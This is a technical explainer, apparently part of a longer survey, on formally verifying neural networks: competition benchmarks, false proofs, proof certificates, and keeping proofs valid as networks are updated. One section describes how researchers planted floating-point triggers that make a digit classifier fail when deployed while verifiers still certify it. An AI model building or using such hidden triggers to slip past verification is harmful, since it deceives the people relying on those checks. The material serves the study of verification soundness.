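VGG-16, the largest network, has a perfect score, and the vision transformers, which are among the smallest, have the worst. VGG-16 is an image classifier about 10,000 times the size of an ACAS Xu network. Bak, who proposed the benchmark, picked pixels at random and let only those vary, from a single pixel in some problems to the whole image in others. If one pixel varies, only 3 of the 150,528 input numbers vary, so most neurons are stable despite the network's size. If those three colour values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, there are only about 17 million possible images, and a computer could run them all through the network. α,β-CROWN also settled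 the problems in which every pixel varies. Size alone therefore doesn't prevent verification if the permitted change is small enough, but the result doesn't carry over to larger changes.

The lattice networks have only two inputs and the image generators only five, so input splitting works well on them. ACAS Xu has become easy for the same reason. In 2017, Katz and colleagues needed almost eight hours to prove one property for 42 networks. In 2026, α,β-CROWN took about two seconds on each of the first few dozen ACAS Xu problems.

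The traffic-sign networks are hard to verify for a different reason. Their designers rounded many internal values to −1 or 1 to save memory and energy. The rounding function jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, so the output of an unstable neuron can be anything in that range and the bounds are immediately loose. α,β-CROWN found 43 violations in 2025 and 36 in 2026, but no tool proved any traffic-sign property in either year.

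Verification difficulty also depends on the network's parameters, so a network can take much longer to verify after retraining, even if its size and the property being checked stay the same.

### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are particularly hard to verify because of their *attention* layers. For each position in the input (a word or a patch of an image), an attention layer computes weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average values from all positions. The weights and the values both depend on the input, so the layer multiplies two quantities that vary.

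Interval bounds on attention layers loosen with depth. Suppose a layer averages two values, both always exactly 1, with weights p and 1 − p, where p lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The result is always 1, but interval bounds treat the two weights as independent, so they place it between 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 and 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. If a second such layer averages these results, the bounds become 0.64 and 1.44, and after twelve layers they are about 0.07 and 8.9, although the true value is still 1. Linear bounds are tighter because they keep some of the dependence between the weights, but they also loosen with depth.

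The vision transformers in the competition are therefore tiny, with two or three layers and three attention heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation). Their designers also replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with a simpler one. The networks classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. The property to be proved is local robustness with ε = 1/255, half the smallest value used for CIFAR-10 in the certified-training results above. The proposers left out photographs that a simple method could verify and those for which an attack had found a violation. Of the remaining 200 problems, α,β-CROWN proved 125 in 2025 and 123 in 2026, so a year of work on the best-established tool produced no visible progress on these problems.

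The closest thing to a language-model benchmark is safeNLP, and the verified part of it is not a language model. A user of a chatbot might ask whether it is a robot, and EU legislation requires an honest answer. The chatbot first has to recognise the question in all its phrasings. The safeNLP researchers built a recogniser as follows:

1. They took sentences that ask this question, and, for a second network, medical questions that call for caution.
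2. They produced variants of each sentence, by changing letters and words and by having a language model rephrase it.
3. An existing language model turned every variant into a list of numbers, which in this benchmark has 30 entries.
4. They drew the smallest box around the variants of each sentence.
5. A small network with 128 hidden neurons had to give every point in the box the right label.

In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 418 of the 1,080 properties and found violations of the other 662. Both results are hard to interpret. A proof covers the small network but not the language model in front of it, so a new phrasing could fall outside the box. A violation is a list of 30 numbers inside the box that may not correspond to any sentence. The benchmark is useful mainly because it suggests a realistic role for verification, certifying a small filter that screens inputs to a larger system.

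Neither year's benchmarks include a network that writes text. The 1.3-billion-parameter language model in the forgetting experiment described earlier is small by current standards, yet has about 17,000 times as many parameters as the larger vision transformer. Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, but the other factors are no more favourable. Language models have many layers of attention, and the properties worth proving concern large and varied sets of inputs. It is also unclear how to write a requirement such as "gives no dangerous advice" as a formula over outputs.

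Text has the advantage that the number of inputs is finite. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of ten tokens. That is too many to check, but understanding how the model works might shorten the proof. If someone could show that the relevant output depends on only two of the ten tokens, apart from a small bounded influence of the other eight, then 2.5 billion cases would remain, which a computer can check for a small model. Bounding the influence of the other eight is the hard part. A researcher explaining a network can ignore thousands of tiny contributions that usually cancel out, but a researcher proving a bound has to assume that they all push in the worst direction at once. For a model with billions of parameters, their combined worst-case influence would probably outweigh the effect to be proved.

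### Wrong answers

The organisers can check a reported violation by running it, but the competition requires no evidence for a reported proof. A tool loses 150 points for a false proof only if another tool finds a valid violation of the same property. A tool that guessed "proved" would therefore gain points on average whenever the chance of being caught was below 1 in 16. False proofs that come from a bug rather than cheating also go unpenalised wherever violations are hard to find.

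On the vision transformer benchmark, for example, a 2026 entrant called ACT, from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 problems, while the next best tool managed 123. On other benchmarks, the organisers judged ten of ACT's results wrong, including three on ACAS Xu. Nobody found a violation on the vision transformers, but the benchmark's proposers had already removed the photographs for which a strong attack succeeded. They warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools. Even if all 200 properties are true, ACT's proofs could be invalid.

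In 2025 the organisers could not always tell whether a violation was real. Some inputs violated the property on the machine that found them but not on the machine that checked them, because the two machines rounded intermediate results differently. Kaulen and colleagues therefore published two sets of results. Under the exact rule, a violation counts only if the property fails when the organisers rerun the input. Under the tolerant rule, it also counts if the property holds by up to one millionth. The table shows how many wrong results each rule produced, along with the figures for 2026.

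| Tool | 2025, exact rule | 2025, tolerant rule | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |

The 2025 totals are 62 and 495. SobolBox, the sampling tool from the first section, produced most of these errors, and without it the totals are 7 and 58. The counts combine false proofs with a much less dangerous mistake, reported violations that failed the check. For example, a late bug in the code that writes out violations contributed to the 955 wrong results from Agate, another 2026 entrant.

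The exact rule failed to catch some false proofs, even though it sounds stricter. On a benchmark of 200 problems with CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, NNV reported 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN reported 29 violations. That makes 219 answers to 200 problems, so at least 19 problems received both answers. Both tools got full credit under the exact rule, and NNV won the benchmark. Under the tolerant rule, NNV had 19 errors and a score of zero. A year later, NNV proved only 93 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems. Similarly, on the safeNLP benchmark, SobolBox reported that 816 properties held, while α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 and found that only 433 did. If α,β-CROWN was right, at least 383 of SobolBox's answers were false, but the exact rule counted only 21 errors on this benchmark, while the tolerant rule counted 403.

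For 2026 the organisers changed the rule again. The input must now meet the specification exactly, and they rerun the network on it with one fixed version of the software on an ordinary processor. If the output violates the property exactly, the tool that submitted the input gets its points and any tool that reported a proof gets a penalty. If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the submitting tool still gets its points, but no other tool gets a penalty. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise. It makes results reproducible within the competition, but a borderline input can still be a violation on one machine and not on another.

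### Planted violations

Comparing tools exposes a false proof only if at least one of them finds the violation. SoundnessBench, which the α,β-CROWN team proposed, covers the case where none does by including violations that its designers know about and have made hard to find. The usual search for violations starts at some input and repeatedly moves in the direction that brings the output closest to a violation. It misses violations in small regions that these steps don't reach.

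The 2025 version had 50 problems, and α,β-CROWN found a violation in every one. NeuralSAT found violations in 30 but reported proofs for another 12, and CORA reported 18 proofs and no violations. If α,β-CROWN's violations are real, all 30 proofs from the other two tools must be false. Here too, the exact rule penalised none of the tools, while the tolerant rule counted all 30 proofs as errors.

The 2026 benchmark had 60 problems, and in some of them the property was true. α,β-CROWN proved 14 and found violations in 45, with one wrong result. PyRAT, CORA, NeuralSAT and Vibecheck also proved 14 each. This agreement is reassuring, because a tool prone to false proofs would probably have reported more than 14. However, NeuralSAT had eight wrong results, and ACT did not take part.

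The team behind the best tool also designed this test and several other benchmarks. This is a weakness, because a team can more easily hide violations that its own search methods can find. Even a perfect result would be a test in the sense of the first section, because it wouldn't show that the verifier is correct on other networks.

### How rounding changes a network

Computers store most numbers in *floating point*, a binary form of scientific notation with a limited number of digits. The common single-precision format keeps 24 binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, but just above that only the even ones. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 therefore gives 16,777,216 again, and the order of a calculation matters:

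> 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 = 0
>
> 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 + 1 = 1

In double precision, which keeps 53 binary digits, both lines give 1.

Every neuron adds many terms, so its result depends on the number format and the order of addition. Graphics processors divide a long sum into parts and add them in parallel. The order can depend on the chip, the software library and how many inputs the program processes together, and it can vary between runs. In an ordinary network, these differences in the result are tiny and matter only when the output is almost exactly at the limit, as with the disputed violations of 2025.

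Szász and colleagues asked what happens if someone creates such differences on purpose. They distinguish the *theoretical* network, which uses exact real numbers, from the *deployed* network, which is the program that runs on a particular machine. Existing verifiers are designed to bound the theoretical network's output. Some round every lower bound down and every upper bound up so that the verifier's own rounding errors can't make a bound false. The theoretical network's output then lies within the bounds, but the deployed network's output may not.

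One of their constructions is a neuron that adds 512 ones, then adds 2⁵³, then subtracts 2⁵³, in double precision. In this order the result is 512, which is also the exact answer, and a verifier that follows the same order gets 512 as both its lower and upper bound. If the deployed network starts with 2⁵³ instead, the result is 0, because adding 1 to 2⁵³ in double precision leaves it unchanged. The verifier's bounds are then wrong by 512 for the deployed network, even though they are correct for the theoretical one.

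The researchers then used such neurons as triggers. They took a network that recognises handwritten digits with 98.11% accuracy and added neurons that make it give wrong answers when the sum comes out differently. With a trigger sensitive to precision, accuracy was 98.11% in one format and 0.11% in the other. They also tested a trigger sensitive to the order of addition, using PyTorch, a standard software library, on a graphics processor. With the same parameters, the network's accuracy was 0.11% when it handled one image at a time and 98.11% when it handled ten.

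Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, including three of β-CROWN, on four of these altered networks.

| Trigger | Activated in their test environments? | Configurations that detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | yes | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy version | yes, in 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder version | yes, in 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Order of addition, the 512 ones | no, in 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

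The easy version was designed so that the usual order of calculation gives bounds wide enough to include the bad result. The researchers attribute the four successes on the harder version to luck, because they prove that neither interval bounds nor zonotopes are reliable when the order of calculation is unknown. They show that every environment that allows all orders has some sum for which bounds computed in one order miss a value that another order produces.

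These networks are artificial, and anyone who looked for a weight of 2⁵³, about nine quadrillion, would notice it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about honestly trained networks, but much stronger evidence against relying on a verifier when the parameters come from someone who might want to make it give a wrong verdict. The experiment also matters to honest developers, because a new chip, a library upgrade or a different batch size can change what a network computes without any learning, so a proof about the deployed system has to hold these fixed as well as θ.

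Szász and colleagues offer no verifier that avoids the problem. They suspect that finding the worst order of addition is NP-hard, and they expect a practical solution to depend on strong assumptions, such as hardware that always adds in the same known order. A cruder remedy is to allow for every order at once. A textbook result limits the rounding error of a sum of n numbers, in whatever order a computer adds them, to

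> (n − 1) · u · (sum of the absolute values)

where u is 2⁻²⁴ in single precision and 2⁻⁵³ in double precision. For a neuron with 1,000 terms whose absolute values add up to 100, this is about 0.006 in single precision. A verifier could widen the bounds of every neuron by this amount. For the neuron with 512 ones the formula gives about 1,026, so the widened bounds would include 0 and the verifier would no longer certify the network. The cost is looser bounds throughout, which would turn some current proofs into "unknown". This remedy also covers only sums, and a real system has other sources of difference, such as the way a library approximates exponentials.

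### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier is a large program that may contain bugs, whether people or an AI wrote it. A certificate removes the need to trust it. The small network from the last section shows how this works. It had h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(x − 0.5) and y = h1 − 2·h2, and the property was y ≤ 0.6. In the case where both neurons are active, a violation would have to satisfy

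> x − 0.5 ≥ 0 and (1 − x) − 0.6 > 0

A violation in this case would require the two left-hand sides to add up to more than 0, but they add up to −0.1, so no violation exists. The certificate for the case is the pair of multipliers (1, 1), meaning "add the first inequality once and the second once". If only h1 is active, a violation needs 0.5 − x ≥ 0 and x − 0.6 > 0, and the multipliers (1, 1) again give the impossible inequality −0.1 > 0. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist for any set of linear inequalities with no solution. Fixing the state of every unstable ReLU leaves only linear inequalities, so every case of a true property has such a certificate.

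The checker confirms that the listed cases cover all possibilities and computes one weighted sum per case. It doesn't search or select what to split, so it can be a short program that people can inspect or even verify formally. It can also use exact fractions, which eliminates rounding errors in the check.

The main drawback of such a certificate is its size. Checking the third ACAS Xu property for 42 networks took 52,080 splits, which correspond to roughly 52,000 cases. If each of a network's 300 neurons contributes about four inequalities, each case needs up to 1,200 multipliers, and the whole certificate contains up to about 60 million numbers. The 42 networks together have only about half a million parameters. This estimate is high because many multipliers would be zero, but larger networks can need far more cases.

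A certificate also takes time to produce and check. To produce one, the fastest verifiers, which work in ordinary floating point, would have to store the multipliers for each case and make sure they still work in exact arithmetic, because a sum that gives a contradiction after rounding may not give one exactly. Calculating with exact fractions is slow because their numerators and denominators grow along the way. Checking should still take much less time than the original search, since it doesn't have to find good splits and multipliers. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, presented at a conference in Rennes in January 2026, addresses the size of certificates.

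The organisers of VNN-COMP said in 2025 that requiring certificates was a longer-term goal, and Ladner and colleagues repeated this in 2026. Such a rule would make it easy to confirm or reject ACT's 200 proofs on the vision transformers. But it would not help with the altered networks of Szász and colleagues, because a certificate in exact arithmetic is a proof about the theoretical network, and the checker would correctly accept it.

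## What happens to a proof when the network is updated?

A certificate covers one exact set of parameters. The one for the example network (h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(x − 0.5), y = h1 − 2·h2, with y ≤ 0.6 to prove) listed the possible cases and gave a pair of multipliers for each. With both neurons active, the multipliers (1, 1) produced the contradiction −0.1 > 0. Suppose training now changes the weight −2 to −1.9. With both neurons active, y becomes 0.95 − 0.9x, and a violation would need

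> x − 0.5 ≥ 0 and 0.35 − 0.9x > 0

The old multipliers now give the sum 0.1x − 0.15. The terms in x no longer cancel, so a checker would reject the certificate. The property is still true, and the multipliers (0.9, 1) prove it. If the weight had changed to −0.7 instead, y would reach 0.65 at x = 1, and no multipliers would prove the property. Telling the harmless update from the harmful one requires examining the new parameters.

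A developer can verify the new network from scratch, reuse parts of the old proof, or prove that the new outputs stay close enough to the old ones. Verifying from scratch is the simplest approach and works however much the network has changed. For the ACAS Xu networks, where one verification problem now takes about two seconds, there is little reason to do anything else. The other two approaches are worth using when a proof takes minutes or hours and updates are frequent.

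### Replaying the old search

In the example, one multiplier had to change but the list of cases stayed the same. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that uses this kind of similarity. IVAN saves the tree of splits that branch and bound made for the old network and starts verifying the new network from the tree's leaves, the cases that needed no further splitting.

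Reusing the tree can't lead to a false proof, even if the networks differ greatly, though a badly chosen tree wastes time. Each split separates the case where a neuron's sum is negative from the case where it isn't. One of these cases must hold whatever the parameters are, so the leaves cover every input of any network with the same layout. IVAN computes a new bound for each leaf and splits the leaf further if the bound is too loose.

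IVAN also removes splits that barely improved the bound. Suppose the verifier had split the example network on h2 first. It would have computed seven bounds: one for the whole problem, one for each half and one for each of the four final cases. Replaying the tree on the new network takes only the last four. The split on h2 left the bound at 0.75 in both halves, so IVAN removes it. Only the two cases for h1 remain, and two bounds prove the property.

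Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on small image classifiers and the ACAS Xu networks. They updated the networks by rounding the parameters to 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which developers do to make networks faster. In a separate stress test, they randomly changed every weight by 2%, 5% or 10%. The table shows IVAN's speedup over the same verifier starting from scratch.

| Network | Neurons | 16-bit | 8-bit | 2% | 5% | 10% |
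|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 9.5 | 3.1 | – | – | – |
| Handwritten digits, fully connected | 512 | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional | 9,508 | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,852 | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 6,244 | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 6,756 | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

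IVAN helps most on hard problems. The largest gain was on a digit problem that took 75.5 seconds from scratch and 1.7 seconds with IVAN, because pruning had cut a tree of 345 nodes to 14 leaves. In the same experiment, 83 easy problems gained almost nothing, but together they took only 16 seconds.

With 10% noise, IVAN was slower than verifying from scratch on four of the five networks, because the old splits no longer suited the new network. None of these updates came from training on new data, so the table is only indirect evidence about networks that keep learning. Ugare and colleagues argue that even 2% noise on every weight changes a network more than fine-tuning usually does, so fine-tuning would be among the cases where IVAN helps. But if a network is retrained from scratch, its 17th neuron, for example, doesn't correspond to the 17th neuron of the old one, so there is no reason to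 expect the old tree to help.

If an update has broken the property, the verifier can stop at the first violation it finds, so the order in which it visits the leaves matters. *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that starts with the leaves most likely to contain a violation, judging by their depth in the tree and their old bounds. On 1,445 problems across 15 networks, made by rounding or pruning five originals, the tool was clearly faster than IVAN where a violation existed. It was about as fast where the property held, as one would expect, because a proof has to cover every leaf whatever the order.

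### Reusing results from inside the proof

IVAN reuses decisions about where to split. Reusing the old proof's results is riskier, because they may be false for the new parameters. For example, Elsaleh and colleagues store conflicts, which are impossible combinations of neuron states. These are valid only for an unchanged network, so after an update the verifier has to discard them all and collect new ones.

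Conflicts can still speed up verification of each version. Elsaleh and colleagues took 491 hard queries from a procedure that trains a network to certify a spacecraft docking controller. The procedure retrains the network whenever the verifier finds a violation. When a query timed out, the verifier halved the input region and passed the conflicts on to both halves. The average time fell from 84 to 44 seconds. Another test measured how far each of 1,000 digit images can change before its label changes, and the average time fell from 316 to 234 seconds. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) similarly applies IVAN's method to a series of queries about one unchanged network.

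Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, reuse an old proof after an update by rechecking it one layer at a time. The old proof contains a set of possible values for each layer. After an update, the verifier checks whether each layer still maps the previous layer's old set into its own old set. If every layer passes, and the last set still satisfies the specification, the new network is safe. Each layer's check is a small, separate problem, so different machines can run the checks at the same time.

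In the example network, the intervals [0, 1] for h1 and [0, 0.5] for h2 are enough to prove the weaker property y ≤ 1. If training changes the −0.5 inside h2 to −0.6, h2 lies in [0, 0.4], which is inside the old interval, so the old result about the last layer still applies. If it changes to −0.4, h2 can reach 0.6 and the check fails. The verifier can then enlarge the interval and carry it forward through the layers until the result fits inside the old set for a later layer. If it never fits, the verifier has to start again. Loose sets are normally a drawback, but they help here because they leave room for the network to change.

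Cheng and Yan tried this on a one-tenth-scale model car whose network picks the next point to steer towards from a camera image. They verified only the layers after the convolutions, because the tools of the time couldn't handle the rest, and fine-tuned those layers four times in succession. The property still held each time, and the checks took 38%, 4%, 5% and 9% as long as the original verification. These figures count only the slowest of the parallel checks, so they reflect the wait when all the checks run at once, not the total computing saved.

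### When proof sharing fails

A *proof template* is a layer set that the verifier has enlarged so that it can be reused for many queries. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) introduced the idea for families of related queries, such as all the ways to cover a small patch of one image. The verifier chooses a layer k and finds a large box of values there from which the remaining layers always produce the right label. It then propagates each new query only as far as layer k. If the result lies inside the box, the query is proved. A template depends on the parameters after layer k, so updating them invalidates it. In 2022 Ugare and two co-workers showed how to adapt templates to rounded versions of a network and check them again, which is worthwhile if there are many queries to verify on the new version.

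Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, measured how often templates match. They trained 12 networks, each with seven layers of 200 neurons, using six training methods on each of two image collections. For 100 images per network, they generated large families of queries, such as 1,000 random sets of up to 30 pixels that may take any value. At every layer, they recorded how many queries fell inside a single template.

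The results varied widely. Few queries matched at the first layer and more at later ones, but a late match saves less work. Ignoring differences between layers, the speed-up is

> 1 / (1 + c − ρ·(L − k)/L)

where L is the number of layers, ρ the share of queries that match, and c the cost of making and checking templates as a fraction of the normal time. With seven layers and negligible c, a 60% match after layer 2 gives a speed-up of 1.75, while a 90% match after layer 5 gives only 1.35. If nothing matches, any cost makes verification slower.

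Templates fail mainly because of unstable neurons, which can be either active or inactive within a query. A neuron that is unstable in one query is also unstable in any template that contains that query. If 50 queries each have four unstable neurons in a layer of 200, and no neuron is unstable in more than one query, a template for all 50 would have to treat the whole layer as unstable, and its bounds would probably be too loose to prove anything. Das and colleagues therefore measured how many neurons were stable across most queries, and this usually predicted the match rate. In some CIFAR-10 networks, however, most neurons in the early layers were stable but hardly any queries matched, because the intervals themselves differed too much. Certified training generally raised the match rate, so proofs also tend to be easier to reuse in networks that are easier to verify.

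In a larger test, with 750,000 queries per network, the established policy of placing templates after layers 2 and 3 made verification up to 1.9 times as fast. But in 19 of 48 configurations it slowed verification, by as much as 14%. FastCert, the tool that Das and colleagues propose, tries 200 queries per image before deciding where to place templates, or whether to use any. On average, it was only 1.13 times as fast as the fixed policy. The networks never changed during the study. An update adds another source of variation between queries, so templates will probably match less often for a network that keeps learning than they did in this test.

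### Verifying at every step

Wei and Liu, who verify a network repeatedly while it is in use, also keep the old division into cases. They add *interval weights*. The verifier replaces each weight with a small interval around its current value and computes output bounds that hold for every network whose weights lie within these intervals. It recomputes nothing until a weight leaves its interval, and then it builds new intervals around the current values, in the background if possible.

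The main test used a four-layer network, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer, that predicts a person's movements for a robot. Training updated the network one small step at a time. Each step changed a layer's weights by about 0.0005, and the intervals allowed for five times that change.

| What changes at each step | From scratch | Old cases kept | All methods combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 11.6 s | 3.9 s | 0.43 s |
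| Last layer only | 11.4 s | 3.9 s | 0.12 s |
| Permitted inputs only | 11.2 s | 2.4 s | 0.95 s |

On an image classifier with changing weights, the time per step fell from 75 to 8 seconds. The speedup shrinks as the weights change faster, because the intervals must be wider, which makes the bounds looser.

These are large speed-ups, but the verifier didn't prove the property for the whole input set. When all the weights changed, it covered 93.7% of the set starting from scratch and 93.1% using the faster methods. For the remaining 7% or so, it could neither prove the property nor find a violation, and a specification that begins "for all x in X" requires a proof for those inputs too. More computing time might settle them, but an online verifier has little time to spare.

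### Bounding the difference between versions

*Differential verification* compares the two networks directly. Suppose the old proof showed that y ≤ c − m for every x in X, where c is the limit in the specification and m the margin. Suppose also that the new output y′ differs from y by at most d anywhere in X. Then

> y′(x) = y(x) + (y′(x) − y(x)) ≤ (c − m) + d

which is below c whenever m is greater than d. The new network inherits the property without a new search.

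The example network never exceeds 0.5, so its margin below 0.6 is 0.1. Changing the weight −2 to −1.9 changes y by 0.1·h2, and h2 is at most 0.5, so d = 0.05 and the proof carries over. Changing it to −1.7 gives d = 0.15, and the rule fails. The property still holds, since y′ also peaks at 0.5. The rule combines the largest change, at x = 1, with the smallest margin, at x = 0.5, although no single input has both. Splitting the inputs at 0.5 and 0.7 solves this:

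| x | Largest y | Margin | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| 0.7 to 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.15 |

The margin is greater than the change in every row, so the network with −1.7 inherits the property after all.

A verifier could compute d by bounding each network separately and subtracting, but this gives poor results. The example's output ranges from 0 to 0.5 both before and after the change to −1.9, so subtraction only shows that the outputs differ by at most 0.5, ten times the true value. Even two identical networks would seem to differ by 0.5. *ReluDiff* (2020) avoids this by following the difference itself through the layers. If h and h′ are the values entering a layer in the old and new networks, and W and W′ its weights, the sums differ by

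> W′·(h′ − h) + (W′ − W)·h

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the effect of the changed weights. A ReLU never enlarges a difference. For identical networks, both terms are zero at every layer, so the verifier immediately finds d = 0. *NeuroDiff* (2020) tightens the bounds by keeping linear expressions where ReluDiff uses plain numbers, and *DiffRNN* (2020) extends the approach to recurrent networks, which process sequences.

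Changes in early layers can grow on the way to the output. If the −0.5 inside h2 becomes −0.54, h2 changes by at most 0.04, but y changes by up to 0.08 because the last layer doubles h2. In a deep network, repeated multiplication can make d far larger than the margin after even a small update. Computing d exactly is also hard. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) notes that deciding whether two networks stay within a given distance of each other is coNP-complete, which makes it about as hard in the worst case as verifying one network. In practice, a loose bound on d is enough if the margin is large.

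Ugare and colleagues prove a version of the rule for updates to the last layer. The old tree still works if the size of the weight change is at most the margin divided by the largest size of the values entering the layer, where size means the square root of the summed squares. For specifications that combine several outputs, the formula also divides by the size of the combination's coefficients. In the example, the limit is 0.1/√(1² + 0.5²), or about 0.09. This limit does not cover the change from −2 to −1.9, which has size 0.1, because the theorem allows for changes to both weights at once.

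Properties that compare two outputs need a larger margin, because if every score in ACAS Xu can move by d, the gap between two scores can shrink by 2d. The old proof must also have established that margin. A verifier that stops as soon as its bound drops below 0.6 may have proved only y ≤ 0.59, which leaves a margin of 0.01. Running the first proof longer to get a tighter bound may make many later proofs unnecessary.

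Successive updates can use up the margin that the rule guarantees. After the change from −2 to −1.9, the guaranteed margin is only 0.05, and another update of the same size would use it up, although the true margin is still 0.1. Fully verifying the current network restores the guaranteed margin. Between full verifications, comparing each version with the last fully verified one is better than adding up the changes from step to step, because updates in opposite directions partly cancel.

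### Which learners can be checked version by version?

Checking every version is feasible if

> number of properties × time per property / number of machines < time between updates

The 186 ACAS Xu problems would take about six minutes on one machine at two seconds each, or somewhat longer if the hard ones are slower. A developer could therefore retrain these networks every hour and verify each version from scratch. Image classifiers take longer to verify because local robustness needs a separate proof for every image. At eight seconds each, 10,000 images would take 22 hours on one machine, which is fast enough for daily or weekly releases.

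The movement predictor is near the limit. Each check takes 0.43 seconds, so the predictor could update about twice a second but not ten times, and part of its input set would remain unproved. For networks of this size, updating only the last layer is an attractive compromise because checks then take about a quarter as long.

Cursor's coding model has up to five hours between versions, which would be plenty of time to verify a small network, but the model is too large. Reuse speeds up verification by a roughly constant factor, whereas each additional unstable neuron can double the number of cases. IVAN's average speed-up on the image classifiers was 2.4, which in the worst case is enough to handle little more than one extra unstable neuron in the same time. Reuse therefore allows more frequent checks of networks that are already verifiable, but it doesn't make much larger ones verifiable.

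A system can keep an older, verified copy of the network in use while it trains another copy, and switch only when a newer version passes verification. If verification takes ten times as long as an update, the developer can verify every tenth version, and the network in use is always verified, though somewhat out of date. This works as long as the old version remains acceptable in the meantime. A controller that has to adapt to a damaged wing within seconds can't wait for a proof, so any guarantee for it must cover the possible updates before they happen.

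## Can all future updates be certified in advance?

Wei and Liu use interval weights to cover a few small updates at a time, but interval weights can also cover much larger ranges. If every network in such a range meets the specification, training can move θ anywhere inside it without a new proof, whatever the data. The controller with the damaged wing could start adapting immediately, as long as the parameters it needs lie in the range.

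To see how this works, leave the last weight of the example network open:

> y = ReLU(x) + w·ReLU(x − 0.5), for x from −1 to 1

So far w has been −2, and the property to prove is still y ≤ 0.6. Up to x = 0.5 the second ReLU outputs 0, so y is at most 0.5 for any w. From there to x = 1, y follows a straight line from 0.5 to 1 + 0.5w. The property therefore holds exactly when 1 + 0.5w ≤ 0.6, that is, when w ≤ −0.8.

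Nobody can solve for the exact set for a real network, so a program has to compute bounds that hold for every combination of permitted inputs and parameters. As before, intervals over the whole input range give only y ≤ 1 for every negative w, so they certify nothing.

Splitting the inputs from 0.5 to 1 into five pieces of width 0.1 solves this. On the last piece, the first ReLU is at most 1 and the second is at least 0.4, so any w at or below −1 gives y ≤ 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The other four pieces give the same limit on w or a looser one. A more negative w only lowers y, so the lower end of the range can be chosen freely, and [−3, −1] is centered on the current value. Halving the width of the pieces would raise the upper end to about −0.89.

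Suppose a training update would set w = −0.5. The output would then reach 0.75 at x = 1 and violate the property. *Projection* instead sets w to the nearest value in the certified range, w = −1, for which y never exceeds 0.5. Because the bounds are loose, that range excludes w = −0.8, which would also have been safe and is closer to the value from training.

### The largest safe box

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call a safe parameter region a *locally invariant domain*. It is a connected set T of parameter values that contains the current θ and satisfies

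> for all θ′ in T: E[r(θ′, e)] ≤ δ

where e is a random example from the old task, r scores bad behaviour on it and E is the average. If r is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average is the error rate.

Projecting θ onto T after every step makes any training rule safe in this sense. The proof no longer has to track the optimiser's running averages and the stored examples, as a proof about the next step would, because the projection returns θ to T whatever update the optimiser computes. If T is a box, projecting means clamping each parameter between its two limits. An outsider can also check a finished update with little computation, by comparing every parameter with its limits.

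A larger region leaves the network more room to learn, so the aim is:

> maximise size(T), subject to: the worst error rate of any θ′ in T is at most δ

This is intractable for arbitrary shapes, so the method searches among simple ones, mainly boxes. A box can exclude safe networks. If the example's first weight can also vary, the network is y = v·ReLU(x) + w·ReLU(x − 0.5), with current values v = 1 and w = −2. The network with v = 0.6 and w = 0 is safe, since its output never exceeds 0.6. But any box that contains both this network and the current one also contains v = 1 with w = 0, whose output reaches 1. Allowing a wider range for one parameter can also require a narrower range for the other. A safe box can allow v up to 1.1 and w up to −1, or v up to 1.2 and w up to −1.2.

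The search uses a Lagrange multiplier λ, as β-CROWN does, to combine size and safety in one expression:

> size(T) + λ·(δ − bound on the error rate over T)

Gradient steps widen the box, and λ rises whenever the bound exceeds δ, which increases the penalty for further violations. The error rate changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so the search replaces it with a smooth substitute, the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. Afterwards the program computes the certificate for the finished box with the real error rate. Only this last calculation has to be sound, and it takes about four times as much computation as running the network normally.

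The largest box isn't always the most useful. In one run, the boxes that left the most room for learning the second task appeared early in the search, and later growth was mostly in parameters that hardly affect the output. The program therefore saves and certifies several boxes during the search, and training can project onto whichever box suits the new data best.

Another experiment measured how much the choice of directions matters. The network had learned two handwritten digits and then had to learn two more without being told which pair an image came from. With the plain method, its accuracy on the second pair was 20%. Freezing the 5% of parameters that mattered most for the first pair raised this to about 39%. When the program instead used a small sample of the second task to allow more change in the parameters that task needed, accuracy rose to 73%, though results varied widely between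 runs. In all three cases the certificate covers any update within the certified box, but if a developer can't predict the next task, the box may allow little useful learning.

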